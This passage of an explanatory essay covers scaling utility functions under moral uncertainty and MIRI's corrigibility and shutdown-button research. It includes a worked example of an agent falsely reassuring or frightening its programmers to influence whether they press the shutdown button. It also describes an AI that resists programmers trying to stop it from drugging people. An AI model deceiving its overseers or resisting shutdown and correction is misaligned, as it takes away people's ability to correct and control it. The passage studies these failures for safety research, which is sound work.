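| T1 | Down | 4 | 4 |
| T2 | Up | 1 | 5 |
| T2 | Down | 4 | 4 |

Range normalization scores each theory's better option 1 and its worse option 0. Up therefore scores 0.6 and Down 0.4, whichever theory the argument favours, so you always go up. (With only two options, variance normalization leads to the same choice.) But if T1 is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the argument will favour it. According to T1, always going up is then worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always going down is worth 4. The same is true of T2, so you have followed a plan that you knew in advance was worse according to both theories.

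A fixed loudness prior avoids this result. Let one unit of T1 always count as much as w units of T2. If the argument favours T1, you go up only if 0.6 × w is more than 0.4 × 3, so w must be above 2. If it favours T2, you go up only if 0.6 is more than 0.4 × 3 × w, so w must be below 0.5. No value of w meets both conditions, so you never follow the bad plan. This is a good reason to choose a scale and keep to it, but it doesn't show which scale to choose.

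MacAskill and colleagues had already moved in this direction. They measured variance over every option a person might face, weighted by the person's probabilities before any evidence, so that the scales would stay the same from one decision to the next. They accepted that this would be hard to calculate, but said they were describing what makes a choice correct, not a procedure for making one. That answer is less satisfying for an AI, which needs a procedure.

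Gustafsson rejected the proposal for two reasons: it is implausible that what you should do now depends on probabilities you held in the past, and choosing those probabilities as the measure looks ad hoc. The first objection is weaker for a machine, since its designers have to give it some starting probabilities anyway. The second is more serious, because different starting probabilities over options produce different variances, so the choice of scale is still arbitrary, though harder to see.

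Economists have long had a similar problem in comparing how strongly different people want things. Fallenstein and Stiennon noted that an agent unsure about its preferences can learn more about which hypothesis is right, whereas when people in a society have conflicting interests, there may be no fact about who is "right" to learn.

### The shutdown button

MIRI soon met the problem of relative scale again. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong studied how to build an AI that doesn't resist correction by its programmers. In their simplest model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. It has one utility function for normal operation and another that rewards shutting down. The obvious way to combine them is to use the first if the programmers don't press the button and the second if they do.

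The shutdown function represents the same preferences whatever the reward for shutting down, as long as it is higher than the reward for not shutting down. But the number matters a great deal in the combined agent. In the following example, which is not from the paper, normal operation is worth 10 and there is a 50 percent chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent can falsely reassure them, which lowers the chance to 10 percent, or frighten them, which raises it to 90 percent. Either action reduces the value of normal operation by 1.

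| Reward for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Reassure them falsely | Frighten them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **6.0** | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | **15.0** | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent leaves the programmers alone only in the middle row. Soares and colleagues therefore considered setting the reward equal to the most the agent could get from normal operation. Balancing the two functions works only briefly, according to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reproduces online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After a setback, normal operation is worth less, so the agent again has a reason to get the button pressed.

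The loudness result doesn't apply directly to this agent. Fallenstein and Stiennon assumed that an agent can't affect which preferences are right, which let them ignore the lowest value of each utility function. This agent can affect which function applies, so adding a constant to one function can change the agent's behaviour.

The connection appeared in an online discussion of the paper, which Soares announced on the forum LessWrong on 20 October 2014 (GreaterWrong, 2014). A reader from outside MIRI proposed an agent that would plan as if the button had a fixed probability of being pressed, whatever the agent did. This restores the assumption behind the loudness result. A commenter who wrote as a MIRI researcher replied that the fixed probability was redundant once the designers had chosen how to compare the two utility functions. Making shutdown twice as probable would have the same effect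 as doubling the shutdown utility function, a point for which the commenter cited the loudness note.

Another problem with the proposal soon came up. Someone could offer the agent a deal in which it gives up 1 unit of normal utility now and gets 2 back if the button counts as unpressed. Even when the programmers have pressed the button, the agent gives weight to the imagined case in which they haven't. It would gain 1 unit in that case, so it may accept the deal even though it will actually lose 1. The MIRI commenter agreed that people could exploit the agent in this way.

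Uncertainty about preferences also does not make an agent open to correction. Soares and colleagues described an AI that must maximize people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. It would learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist programmers who tried to stop it from drugging people. No choice of loudness would fix this, because the designers told the AI to learn the wrong thing.
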